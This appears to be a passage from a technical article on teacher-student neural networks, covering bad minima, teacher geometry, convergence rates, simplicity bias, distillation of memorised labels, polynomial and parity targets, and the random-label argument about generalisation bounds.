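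The smallest example has six student units and six teacher units. Five student units nearly match five teacher units, but each also tilts towards the sixth teacher unit. The last student unit points mostly away from that sixth teacher unit and corrects part of the error. Matching the teacher would require turning the last student unit around and removing the tilt from the other five, but the first small steps of that change raise the loss.

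These minima are bad only in that the fit is not exact. For the six-unit teacher, the loss at the bad minimum is 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for a student that always outputs the teacher's average. The stuck student therefore explains about 97.5% of the variance in the teacher's outputs, which a researcher who accepts an approximate fit would count as a success.

Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3% at each setting. With one extra unit, the failure rate rises with teacher size much as it does at equal width, but it reaches 5.5% at 14 units instead of 7. Failures with two extra units could therefore appear for teachers of more than 18 units, which Safran and Shamir did not test.

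### Why one more unit helps

Splitting a unit in two leaves the student's function unchanged but can turn a local minimum into a saddle point. Suppose a student is stuck at a minimum, and we replace a unit with weights w by two units with weights w/2 each, then change these weights to w/2 + u and w/2 − u, where u is small. The total output of the two units never falls below the old unit's output, because max(0, p) + max(0, q) is at least max(0, p + q). It rises only where one unit is on and the other is off, which is near the old unit's threshold. If the student's output there was too low on average, this change lowers the loss, so the student is no longer at a minimum.

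Safran and colleagues proved that every bad minimum of an equal-width student contains a unit that can be split with this effect, if the lengths of the student's weight vectors sum to at most M. They did not prove that this condition always holds, but it held at every minimum they found for teachers of 6 to 100 units. At those minima, splitting any one of the units would have worked. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) described several infinite families of symmetric bad minima and proved that two extra units remove them all. For one of the families, one extra unit is enough.

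These results concern minima that already exist in the narrower student. A wider student can have new ones, and many runs end at some of them, since 49.1% of runs with one extra unit failed. Extra width also complicates the last stage of training. With equal widths, the loss near a perfect fit is shaped like a bowl, so gradient descent with small enough steps is guaranteed to converge if it starts nearby. Safran and colleagues proved that adding even one unit removes this shape around the perfect fits that use every unit.

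### Which teachers are hard to learn

Perpendicular teacher units are convenient for theory, but they are only one arrangement. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared three ways of drawing a teacher:

- Spread-out teachers ("maximally dissimilar") have weight vectors that point in directions as different as possible. Half of the output weights are 1 and half are −1.
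- Standard teachers have independent, normally distributed hidden weights and no biases, as in much of the theoretical literature. Their output weights have random signs.
- Bunched teachers ("minimally dissimilar") have weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction. All output weights are 1, and the biases are evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5.

For each setting, the researchers drew ten teachers and trained students of the same width on 10,000 Gaussian inputs. They simulated gradient flow and then switched to a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss to finish slow runs. A run succeeded if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. For ReLU networks, the success rates were:

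| Setting | Spread-out | Standard | Bunched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units, 2 inputs | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 units, 2 inputs | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 units, 2 inputs | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 units, 4 inputs | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 units, 8 inputs | 82% | 79% | 63% |

According to the paper's table, each percentage comes from 1,500 runs, though ten teachers with 50 students each would give 500. The small number of teachers matters more, because teachers of the same type varied widely in difficulty. At 16 units, at least four out of five runs did not finish, so those results are weak evidence of which type is easier. The ranking was broadly the same with two other activation functions, softplus (a smoothed ReLU) and tanh. None of the 1,500 runs succeeded for bunched softplus teachers with eight units and two inputs.

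A student with four units and two inputs has 17 weights and biases. By the earlier dimension count, it has no chance of fitting 10,000 random real-valued labels exactly. When the labels came from a teacher instead, it fit them exactly in 31% to 65% of runs.

There were two kinds of failure. In some, a student unit's threshold had moved outside the data, so the unit was either off or on for every training input. In others, every threshold was still within the data, but the units had settled in a poor arrangement. In the smallest example of a poor arrangement, both student units match the same teacher unit and leave the other teacher unit unmatched. Bunched and standard teachers produced more out-of-range failures, and spread-out teachers produced more poor arrangements.

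The spread-out and bunched teachers differ in their directions, signs and biases, so Sandbrink and colleagues also tried spread-out teachers with equal signs and bunched teachers with mixed signs. Both were only slightly easier to fit than the original bunched teachers. The equal-sign teachers mainly sent units out of range, and the mixed-sign teachers mainly led to poor arrangements. Only teachers with both varied directions and varied signs were easy to fit.

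Experiments with a single unit suggest why signs matter. When the student's output weight started with the opposite sign to the teacher's, no run succeeded, whatever the initial angle between their weight vectors. This follows because gradient flow in a ReLU network keeps v² − |w|² − b² constant for each unit, where v is the output weight, w the input weight vector and b the bias. This quantity started at zero here, so v could reach zero only if w and b did too. A unit whose weights are all zero receives no gradient, so v could never change sign.

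A higher learning rate for the output weights changes this balance, so v can pass through zero while w is still nonzero. In the larger networks, speeding up the output layer and slowing down the hidden biases raised the success rate, mainly because fewer units went out of range. Speeding up the biases lowered the success rate, and replacing gradient flow with the Adam optimiser did not help. How hard a teacher is to fit therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

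Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which students twice as wide as the teacher rarely matched certain hard teachers. This result limits what we can conclude from the experiments with perpendicular units, where two extra units were enough.

### Slow runs and stuck runs

A student can appear stuck for a long time before it reaches a perfect fit. Goldt and colleagues analysed students that see each example only once, in the limit of very high-dimensional inputs and few hidden units. Without label noise or weight decay, a student at least as wide as the teacher eventually learns it perfectly, but the error first plateaus at an almost constant value. During the plateau, all student units resemble all teacher units about equally. The error falls quickly only after each student unit starts to specialise in one teacher unit. These results are consistent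 with the failures above, since the teachers in Goldt and colleagues' examples are small, and Safran and Shamir found no bad minima for teachers with fewer than six units.

Progress can also be slow at the end of training. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, started students with the teacher's architecture close to the teacher's own weights. The eigenvalues λ of the Hessian there measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Each direction contributes a part of the loss that shrinks as e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. This part falls to a hundredth of its initial size by t = 2.3 when λ = 1, but takes until t = 230 when λ = 0.01. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue therefore determines how fast the last of the loss disappears.

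Couto and colleagues found many eigenvalues near zero for quadratic activation functions and for the error function (an S-shaped curve), and these eigenvalues moved closer to zero as the networks grew. Training may therefore take very long to fit a large teacher perfectly, even from a good starting point. If a run stops after a fixed number of steps, we can't tell from that alone whether training was slow or had reached a bad minimum. The curvature checks of Safran and Shamir and the second-order method of Sandbrink and colleagues help distinguish the two.

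The number of nonzero eigenvalues also shows how many weights the teacher's function effectively depends on. A network with 5 inputs, 10 hidden units and no biases has 60 weights. If its activation function is linear, the network reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs, and only 5 eigenvalues are nonzero. With the quadratic activation x + εx², its output is a quadratic without a constant term, which has 20 coefficients, and 20 eigenvalues are nonzero. With the error function, all 60 were nonzero in the numerical tests. ReLU networks have fewer nonzero eigenvalues than weights if both layers are trained, because rescaling gives each hidden unit at least one direction in which the loss is flat. Fitting two teachers with the same number of weights can therefore be problems of very different complexity.

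### A teacher as a sample of functions

Any labels that a student fits exactly are also teacher labels, because a teacher with the student's final weights would produce them. If an architecture can fit every labelling of the inputs, the possible teacher labels are therefore the same as the possible random labels, but their probabilities differ. For larger datasets, there are labellings that no teacher can produce, and random labels are increasingly likely to be among them as the dataset grows.

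A perceptron with two weights and no bias shows the difference in probability. Place four points around the origin at angles of 0, 10, 20 and 90 degrees. As we saw earlier, the perceptron can produce 8 of the 16 labellings of four points. If we draw its weight vector in a random direction, the probability of each labelling is the share of directions that produce it:

| Labelling, or its opposite | Random teacher | Coin tosses |
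|---|---|---|
| All four points alike | 50% | 12.5% |
| 90° differs from the rest | 38.9% | 12.5% |
| 0° differs from the rest | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| 0° and 10° differ from 20° and 90° | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| The eight labellings it can't produce | 0% | 50% |

The teacher gives the three neighbouring points the same label 89% of the time, while coin tosses do so 25% of the time.

This also affects how often a random student fits the labels before training. Each labelling has some probability p of coming from a random network. If the teacher and the student are drawn in the same way, the chance that they agree on all the training points is the sum of p² over all labellings, which is 20% here. If the labels are coin tosses, the chance is 1/2ⁿ for n points, whatever the architecture, which is 6.25% for four points. The chance is never lower for teacher labels than for coin tosses, because the sum of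 p² is smallest when all labellings are equally likely. The comparison is less clear for real-valued labels. When Karhadkar and colleagues counted regions, labels on a parabola had an advantage over both teacher and random labels.

### Random networks compute simple functions

The same preference appears with more inputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studied perceptrons whose inputs are strings of zeros and ones. Suppose a perceptron has seven inputs, no bias term, and weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. All seven weights are negative one time in 128, and the perceptron then outputs 0 on all 128 strings. Coin tosses would produce that labelling with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The paper proved that the number of strings such a perceptron labels 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 127. That number is between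 45 and 83 only about 30% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% of the time for coin tosses, so the perceptron produces very lopsided labellings far more often than chance would.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives a more general reason to expect simple functions from deep networks. It builds on earlier work on input-output maps, in which random inputs should mostly lead to simple outputs if the map has a short description, is nonlinear, and has many more inputs than outputs. Here the map takes the weights as input and returns the function the network computes. It has a short description even for a large network, since the procedure is only to insert the weights and evaluate the network, and very many weight settings can compute the same function. This argument is by analogy and doesn't prove the bias for any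 particular architecture.

Later tests support the idea, though how simple a random teacher is depends on its architecture and on how its weights are drawn. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Teney and colleagues showed in 2024 that most of the weight space of an untrained network corresponds to functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues found that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. They also weakened this bias towards simple functions by moving networks into a "chaotic" regime, which made generalisation worse.

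A randomly drawn teacher is a lenient benchmark because, although it guarantees that a fit exists, it rarely produces the complicated labellings that the same architecture could also fit. A student that succeeds on a hundred random teachers may still fail on those labellings. To test them, an experimenter has to choose the teacher's weights deliberately, as Sandbrink and colleagues did, or train the teacher on difficult data first.

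Students matched bunched teachers less often than spread-out ones, even though a bunched teacher's output looks simpler. Its output varies mostly along one direction and only curves upwards. A few student units can approximate such a smooth shape in many ways, but reaching a loss of 10⁻¹⁸ requires matching every one of the teacher's thresholds, which may partly explain the difference.

### A teacher that has memorised random labels

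The distinction between teacher labels and random labels is less clear if the teacher has itself learned random labels. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teachers to fit random labels perfectly. They then trained students on part of the same dataset and tested them on the rest. The students learned from soft labels, which are the probabilities the teacher assigned to each class, instead of the original labels.

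In a small example, a teacher with 100 hidden units memorised random labels from three classes for points in a plane. Students trained on the class labels of 60% of the points got about 30% of the held-out labels right, which is about chance. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50% right, although the original labels did not depend on the points' positions.

A linear classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose a teacher with 1,600 weights has memorised 2,400 random two-class labels, which is below the limit of two per weight. Its score for an input x is w·x, and the sign of the score gives the class. A student then receives the scores for 1,920 of the examples (80%). Each score is a linear equation in the 1,600 unknown weights, so the student can solve for the weights and reproduce the 480 held-out labels. A student given only the classes could also fit its 1,920 examples,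 but it would predict the other 480 no better than chance.

In general, the student can recover the teacher once it has at least as many scores as the teacher has weights. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments with 1,600 weights, students that saw 80% of the data reached 99% accuracy on the held-out labels when the whole dataset had about 1.26 examples per weight, close to the predicted 1.25. With fewer examples, students could still do better than chance.

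Soft labels contain this information only if they preserve the differences between the teacher's scores. The probability of each class is proportional to e^(z/τ), where z is its score and τ is a number called the temperature. With scores of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At a temperature of 0.1, the first probability is almost exactly 1, so the label effectively identifies only the top class. At very high temperatures, all the probabilities become nearly equal, and the differences are lost again.

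Students that were ReLU networks with 500 hidden units behaved less smoothly. With enough data, their accuracy on the held-out labels jumped to 100% during training, as they switched from storing the soft labels to reproducing the teacher's whole function. Behrens and Zdeborová found that students could also predict held-out labels when both teacher and student were copies of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained the teacher on 6,000 random number sequences, each with a random label from 1,000 classes. Students that saw its soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences predicted 21%, 52% and 65% of the held-out labels, respectively, compared with 0.1% by chance.

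Such data count as random if the student is trained only on the class labels of examples that the teacher memorised perfectly, because those labels are the original random draws, even though a teacher supplied them. They count as teacher data if the student is trained on informative soft labels. The teacher's weights were determined by chance, but they link every input to its soft label by a fixed rule that the student can learn.

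On new inputs, even the teacher's plain class labels are teacher data, because they come from the teacher's function rather than the original random draw. A student can therefore learn them from examples.

A student that predicts held-out labels from the soft labels of other examples has not memorised the held-out labels in the sense used here. Soft labels are therefore unsuitable for measuring trained capacity.

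## Polynomial labels, whose complexity is set by the degree

Students reproduce some teachers far more often than others, and a teacher's width doesn't predict which ones. A polynomial's complexity is easier to control through its degree k, the largest number of input coordinates multiplied together in any one term. Each increase in k adds a known number of possible terms.

### Fitting points on a parabola and fitting the curve

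A finite ReLU network can match a parabola at the training inputs, but its straight pieces can only approximate the whole curve. We can calculate how close they come.

Take y = x² on [−1, 1] and cut the interval into m equal pieces of length h = 2/m. A straight line between two neighbouring points on the parabola lies above the curve by at most h²/4, halfway along. Lowering the whole graph by h²/8 divides this error equally between the middle and the ends of each piece, so the largest error becomes

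h²/8 = 1/(2m²).

Unequal pieces can't do better, because the longest would be longer than 2/m. The smallest possible generalisation error falls even faster, as 2/(45m⁴).

| Pieces | Largest error | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0028 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.0000044 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00000000044 |

Each hidden unit adds at most one bend, so a network with 20 units has at most 21 pieces and must be off from the parabola by at least 0.0011 at some point. Adding layers lowers the error much faster than adding units to one layer. A layer can fold the interval in half, so that every bend made by the next layer appears twice in the final graph. Ten layers of a few units each can therefore follow the parabola with 1,024 pieces.

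These are best cases, and fitting the training set doesn't guarantee them. Suppose the inputs are ten evenly spaced points from −0.9 to 0.9. A network that joins the ten labels with straight lines has zero training error and misses the parabola by 0.01 halfway between neighbours. A network with spare units can match the same ten labels and miss the parabola by far more between them. A researcher using polynomial labels can therefore require an exact fit on the training set, but has to choose an error tolerance for new inputs.

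### When polynomial labels differ from random ones

A polynomial of degree at most k in d0 variables has (d0+k choose k) coefficients. Each term can be written as a product of exactly k factors by filling any empty places with 1. In two variables with k = 3, for example, x₁x₂ becomes 1·x₁·x₂. Each term is then a choice of k factors from d0 + 1 options (the d0 variables and 1), with repetition allowed and order ignored, and there are (d0+k choose k) such choices.

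| Input variables | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 56 | 126 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4,598,126 |

Let P be the number of coefficients in a polynomial of the given degree. Each of the n examples gives one linear equation for these coefficients. If n is at most P and the inputs are in no special arrangement, the equations are independent and have a solution for any labels. For example, any three points with different inputs lie on a parabola or a straight line. In this case, any list of random labels could therefore also have come from a polynomial, and random and polynomial labels differ only in how probable each list is.

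That difference can still be large. If the three coefficients of a parabola are drawn independently from [−1, 1], its labels at 0.5 and 0.6 have a correlation of 0.994, while random labels have a correlation of zero. The limit on the coefficients also excludes some lists of labels. For example, the labels 1, −1 and 1 at the inputs −1, 0 and 1 lie on 2x² − 1, but Karhadkar and colleagues never draw a coefficient of 2.

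Once n exceeds P, most lists of labels lie on no polynomial of the chosen degree. Four evenly spaced points lie on a parabola only if

y₄ − 3y₃ + 3y₂ − y₁ = 0.

The labels that a quadratic in one variable gives to four equally spaced inputs satisfy y₄ − 3y₃ + 3y₂ − y₁ = 0. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 give 16 − 27 + 12 − 1 = 0. Four independent draws from [−1, 1] satisfy this equation with probability zero, and every further example adds another equation. A quadratic in five variables has 21 coefficients, so the 22nd example is the first whose label follows from the others. Testing whether a network can use a polynomial rule, rather than store smooth but otherwise unconstrained labels, therefore requires more examples than the polynomial has coefficients. *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression* (Emschwiller, Gamarnik et al., 2020) uses polynomial approximations to study when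 a student network that fits a teacher's labels must also predict well.

The change is more gradual if the polynomial's sign assigns each point to one of two classes. By Cover's count, quadratics in five variables can still produce half of all labellings of 42 points in general position.

### Two cubics, one learned early and one late

The number of coefficients determines how many examples are needed to determine a polynomial, but not how quickly gradient descent finds it. In the simplest case, the label is y = g(θ·x), where g is a polynomial in one variable and θ is a vector of length 1, so the label depends on the input only through one hidden direction. The inputs are independent standard normal draws. The student is a single unit that already has the right g and learns θ by adjusting its weight vector w, also of length 1. The overlap m = w·θ measures its progress, and is 1 at the solution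 and typically about 1/√d0 in size at a random start.

Hermite polynomials make this problem easy to analyse. The first four are

- He₁ = z
- He₂ = z² − 1
- He₃ = z³ − 3z
- He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

When z is a standard normal variable, the average product of two different Hermite polynomials is zero. For example, the product of He₁ = z and He₃ = z³ − 3z is z⁴ − 3z², which has average 3 − 3 = 0. Every polynomial is a constant plus a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. The cubic z³, for instance, equals He₃ + 3He₁.

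*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) showed that the difficulty depends on the information exponent p. In this setting, p is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient in the Hermite expansion. It is 1 for z³ and 3 for z³ − 3z, although both have degree 3.

The expected squared error shows why this matters. Apart from noise, it is

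- 18(1 − m) + 12(1 − m³) for z³
- 12(1 − m³) for z³ − 3z

Its slope with respect to m has size 18 + 36m² for the first cubic and 36m² for the second. With 3,000 inputs, m² is about 1/3,000 at a random start, so the slopes are about 18 and 0.012, and the first cubic pushes the student towards θ about 1,500 times as strongly. At m = 0.5 the slopes are 27 and 9, so the ratio has fallen to 3.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that when each example appears only once, a student that starts with a positive overlap needs roughly d0 examples for p = 1, d0·log d0 for p = 2, and d0^(p−1) for larger p, up to logarithmic factors. Part of this growth comes from the weak slope near m = 0, which is proportional to m^(p−1), and the rest comes from noise in individual examples. Small learning rates keep the noise from overwhelming the weak signal but lengthen the search.

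For z³ − 3z with 3,000 inputs, d0² is nine million. In simulations of this case with 90 million examples, the student used almost all of them to reach a substantial overlap. When Ben Arous and colleagues instead started the student at m = 0.5, it converged quickly in runs of 1.5 million examples.

A single ReLU unit has information exponent 1, so every teacher with one ReLU unit is easy by this measure. Polynomials let an experimenter raise the exponent while keeping one hidden direction. Other functions can also have high exponents. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives the example t²·e^(−t²), which has exponent 4. These results don't explain why more activation regions contained a fit for parabolas, because with only one input variable there is no hidden direction to find.

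The information exponent affects how much data the student needs to find the rule. But a wide network in the lazy regime can fit either cubic on a finite training set, just as it can fit random labels.

### Fixed features and the cost of each degree

A random-feature network keeps its random hidden weights fixed and trains only the output weights. Training it with squared loss is a convex problem, so there are no bad local minima. In *Random features and polynomial rules*, Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2024) studied how such networks learn from polynomial teachers. They derived their theory using approximate methods from statistical physics and compared it with simulations.

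To learn the degree-k part of a polynomial, these networks need on the order of d0^k examples and at least on the order of d0^k hidden units. In the main experiment, a network with 30 inputs and 10,000 hidden units learned the sign of a random polynomial with equally strong linear and quadratic parts. The network used the ELU activation function, which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z.

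The test error fell in steps. The network learned the linear part once the number of examples was comparable to the number of inputs, 30, and the quadratic part once it was comparable to the number of pairs of inputs, 435. The error then rose to a peak as the number of examples approached the number of hidden units, 10,000. Aguirre-López and colleagues explain the peak by treating the higher-degree parts of the random features as noise. Near the limit of what the output weights can fit, the network uses this noise to match the labels. A student that was a polynomial of the right degree would not have this peak.

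With a linear teacher, the network learned the rule from few examples, but its error rose again when the number of examples was comparable to d0². It had begun to fit quadratic features before there was enough data to rule them out. More training data can therefore make predictions worse, even when the rule is simple and the training problem has no bad minima.

In another experiment, the teacher was purely cubic, with every term a product of three different inputs. The ELU network could learn it, but a ReLU network's error stayed at 50% because its hidden units had no biases. Since max(0, s) = s/2 + |s|/2, a two-layer ReLU network without biases computes a linear function plus a function that has the same value at x and −x. A purely cubic polynomial changes sign between x and −x, so only the linear part could help, and a linear function is uncorrelated with this teacher's polynomial. Adding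 biases would remove this restriction, but training the hidden weights as well would not.

The same ReLU network has enough hidden units to fit a few thousand of these cubic labels exactly. Thus, although polynomial labels follow a simple rule, the network can fit them perfectly and still have test accuracy at chance, as it does with random labels.

### Training methods that need fewer examples

The search for z³ − 3z is long partly because of how ordinary gradient descent uses the labels. Each step multiplies the label y by a function of the student's input and weights, so early in training it can only detect the weak correlation with y itself. The squared label is more informative. The Hermite expansion of (z³ − 3z)² contains He₂ with a weight of 18, so the squared labels have information exponent 2 instead of 3.

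The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent obtainable by transforming the labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that for a non-constant polynomial it is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. An algorithm that uses the right transformation can therefore avoid the steep growth with p.

Gradient descent can produce such a transformation without changing the dataset. Suppose it takes two steps on the same example. The first step shifts the weights by an amount proportional to y, so the gradient at the second step contains terms in y² and higher powers. But if the first step is tiny, these terms are too small to matter.

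In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) worked out how large that step must be. In one of their methods, the student updates its output weight, then uses the new value to update its hidden weights on the same example. For z³ − 3z, the student needs about d0² examples if the output layer's learning rate η is below about 1/√d0. Above that threshold, the number falls in proportion to 1/η², reaching about d0, up to logarithmic factors, when η is nearly constant. In a simulation with 50 inputs, the number also stayed flat and then fell as η increased.

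Another method averages the loss over nearby weight settings, which smooths out some of the noise. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), this lowers the requirement from d0^(p−1) to d0^(p/2) for p above 2. The table compares the approaches for 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Rule | Fixed features | One pass, ordinary steps | One pass, smoothed loss | Transformed labels |
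|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 1 billion | 1 million | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |

For z³, fixed features would need about 1,000 examples to learn the linear part, which accounts for 60% of the variance, but a billion to learn the rest.

A recent result limits how far these improvements extend. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs roughly d0^(p−1) steps when p is at least 2, even without the usual constraint that the weight vector has length 1. However, *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that a two-layer network trained one layer at a time can learn typical polynomials of several hidden directions from about d0 examples, in time proportional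 to d0².

Reusing data doesn't always help equally. Full-batch gradient flow uses every example at every moment, yet its best known guarantees still depend on the information exponent. Tsiolis and colleagues think the learning rate explains this, since gradient flow takes infinitely small steps. Reuse can also help for another reason. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies even targets, for which transforming the labels can't remove a factor of log d0 from the number of examples needed.

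### Parity, a single term that is hard to find

Sparse parity is the standard hard case. Each of the d0 input coordinates is 1 or −1, and the label is the product of a fixed set of k coordinates, which is a polynomial with only one term.

The label depends only on how many of the k coordinates are −1, a number from 0 to k. The threshold construction for points on a line can therefore label every possible input correctly with only k + 1 ReLU units.

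The examples also contain enough information to identify the k coordinates. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than d0 random examples usually suffice. Gradient descent has difficulty because someone who knows all but one of the relevant coordinates can still only guess the label, and the product of any wrong set of coordinates is uncorrelated with it. Transforming the labels doesn't help either, because a label can only be 1 or −1, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label.

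*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that fully connected networks of bounded size, with initial weights that favour no direction, need at least about d0^(k−1) online gradient steps when k is 2 or more. With 100 coordinates, the conjectured minimum is about 10,000 steps for k = 3 and ten billion for k = 6. Researchers have proved similar bounds under more specific assumptions.

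Experimenters can also change the difficulty of sparse parity without changing the number of possible rules very much. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tested two-layer ReLU networks on parities of 2 out of 400 coordinates, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. There are 79,800, 161,700 and 230,300 possible rules respectively, so the largest number is only about three times the smallest. By the conjecture, the number of steps should grow much more, from about 400 to 10,000 and then 125,000.

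Parity can be hard to learn even when the loss has no bad local minima with the smallest possible weights. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers tree tensor networks, which combine inputs two at a time through small tables of adjustable numbers. A tree with one fewer table than there are input bits can compute the parity of all of them, and the paper proves that no such minimum obstructs this task. From one half-learned state, however, every path that lowers the loss is very flat at first. Moving a small distance t along it lowers the loss by roughly t raised to a power that is at least half the number of bits. With 20 bits and a power of 10, a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by about one ten-billionth.

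### Networks that compute polynomials

If each hidden unit raises its weighted sum to the power k instead of applying ReLU, the network computes a polynomial, and a polynomial target can be realisable. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, analysed such networks without biases:

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ · (wᵢ·x)^k, with i running from 1 to d1.

Every term in the output has degree exactly k, so the output has (d0+k−1 choose k) coefficients. As the width d1 grows, the network can compute first a vanishing share of these polynomials, then a positive share, and finally all of them. For cubics in ten variables, which have 220 coefficients, it reaches a positive share at 22 units and all of them at 44 or fewer. For quadratics, it goes directly from a vanishing share to all of them at d1 = d0.

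Cubics in two variables show the difference between the later stages. Setting the second variable to 1 turns them into ordinary cubics in z. Two units can compute z³ + 3z, since

z³ + 3z = ½(z + 1)³ + ½(z − 1)³.

Two units can't compute z³ − 3z, because it has three real roots, but three units can:

z³ − 3z = 2z³ − ½(z + 1)³ − ½(z − 1)³.

Sometimes a network can come as close as we like to a target without reaching it. No two-unit network computes x₁²x₂, but

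[(x₁ + εx₂)³ − x₁³] / (3ε) = x₁²x₂ + εx₁x₂² + ε²x₂³/3

approaches it as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, the output weights are already about 33 and −33, and they grow without limit as the error disappears. Gradient descent could keep lowering the loss forever in such a case, and a researcher who accepts a small enough error would record a fit that doesn't exist.

Extra width makes the loss easier to descend, but Arjevani and colleagues show that for even k it doesn't remove all bad minima. Suppose the target is positive everywhere except at zero, and the network's hidden weights are all zero and its output weights all negative. The network then outputs zero for every input. Small changes to the weights can only make some outputs negative, which raises the loss, so this is a bad local minimum at any width.

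A path out of it still exists. While the hidden weights are zero, we can change an output weight from negative to positive without affecting the loss, and then lower the loss by increasing that unit's hidden weights. More generally, when the width is at least the number of coefficients, we can start from any point and get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss without the loss ever rising along the way. For quadratics, a width of d0 is enough.

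Gradient flow may not take that path. For each unit it keeps v² − |w|²/k constant, so an output weight that starts large enough relative to its hidden weights can never change sign. If every output weight starts this large and has the wrong sign, training can't reach the target. With random signs, the probability of this is at most 1 in 1,024 for ten units, and this bound halves with each additional unit.

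The input distribution also affects how many critical points the loss has. Arjevani and colleagues counted these points, including saddle points, for a one-unit quadratic network approximating a wider quadratic teacher. They treated weight settings that compute the same function as one point and ignored the zero function. With Gaussian inputs, a typical teacher in d0 variables gives d0 critical points. With other input distributions, some teachers give (3^d0 − 1)/2. For ten variables, the two counts are 10 and 29,524.

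Their analysis of the Gaussian case extends to independent inputs with mean zero if the average of x⁴ is three times the square of the average of x². Karhadkar and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from [−1, 1], which doesn't satisfy this condition because the average of x⁴ is 1/5 instead of the required 1/3. The simple count for Gaussian inputs therefore doesn't automatically apply to their quadratic labels, even for a student that can compute quadratics.

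## When fitting the training set implies correct predictions

A network can fit labels that follow a simple rule and still predict new ones at chance, as the ReLU network without biases did with purely cubic labels. An exact fit guarantees correct predictions only under further conditions. Learning theorists traditionally looked for these conditions in the set of functions the network can compute. If the set is small, it is unlikely to contain a function that fits many examples by luck, so a good fit suggests that the fitted function will also predict the labels of new inputs correctly. Zhang and colleagues used random labels to argue that this reasoning can't explain why large networks predict well.

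### The argument from random labels

The argument relies on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match coin tosses. Let H be the set of functions that an architecture can compute, each with outputs of 1 or −1. Toss a fair coin for each of n inputs to get random labels σ₁ to σₙ, find the function in H that agrees with them best, and average its agreement over all possible tosses:

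R(H) = E [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σⱼ σⱼ h(xⱼ) ].

The agreement is 1 if h matches every label and 0 if it matches half of them. R(H) is 0 for a set with only one function, because that function is the same whatever the tosses, and 1 for a set that can fit every labelling. The earlier perceptron with two weights fits 8 of the 16 labellings of its four points exactly and misses one label in each of the others, so R(H) = ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75.

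A standard theorem turns this number into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in H satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The argument then has four steps:

1. Large image networks fit random labels on their training images, perfectly or almost perfectly.
2. For these architectures and images, R(H) is therefore close to its maximum of 1.
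3. With R(H) close to 1, the theorem only limits the test error to about 100%, which is true of any classifier.
4. R(H) doesn't depend on the true labels. The guarantee is just as weak when the same architecture trains on true labels, so it can't explain the good predictions there.

A few random labellings are enough to estimate R(H), which is an average over all labellings. Changing one label changes the best agreement by at most 2/n, so the best agreement hardly varies between draws. With two classes and 50,000 images, an architecture with R(H) below 0.98 would have less than one chance in 20,000 of fitting a random labelling perfectly. Imperfect training can't inflate the estimate, because R(H) depends on the best available weights, which a training run may miss. The experiments used ten or more classes, so Zhang and colleagues inferred R(H) for two-class problems rather than measuring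 it.

Any guarantee that ignores the labels must also hold for random labels, where the training error is zero and the test error on ten classes is 90%. It therefore has to allow a gap of 90 percentage points. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension or on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained network's loss in the worst case, whatever the labels are.

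The error can be small even when the upper limit on it is too high to be useful, so the argument gives no reason to expect bad predictions. It also doesn't show that a network trained on true labels memorises them, and it doesn't rule out guarantees that depend on the labels or on the weights learned from them.

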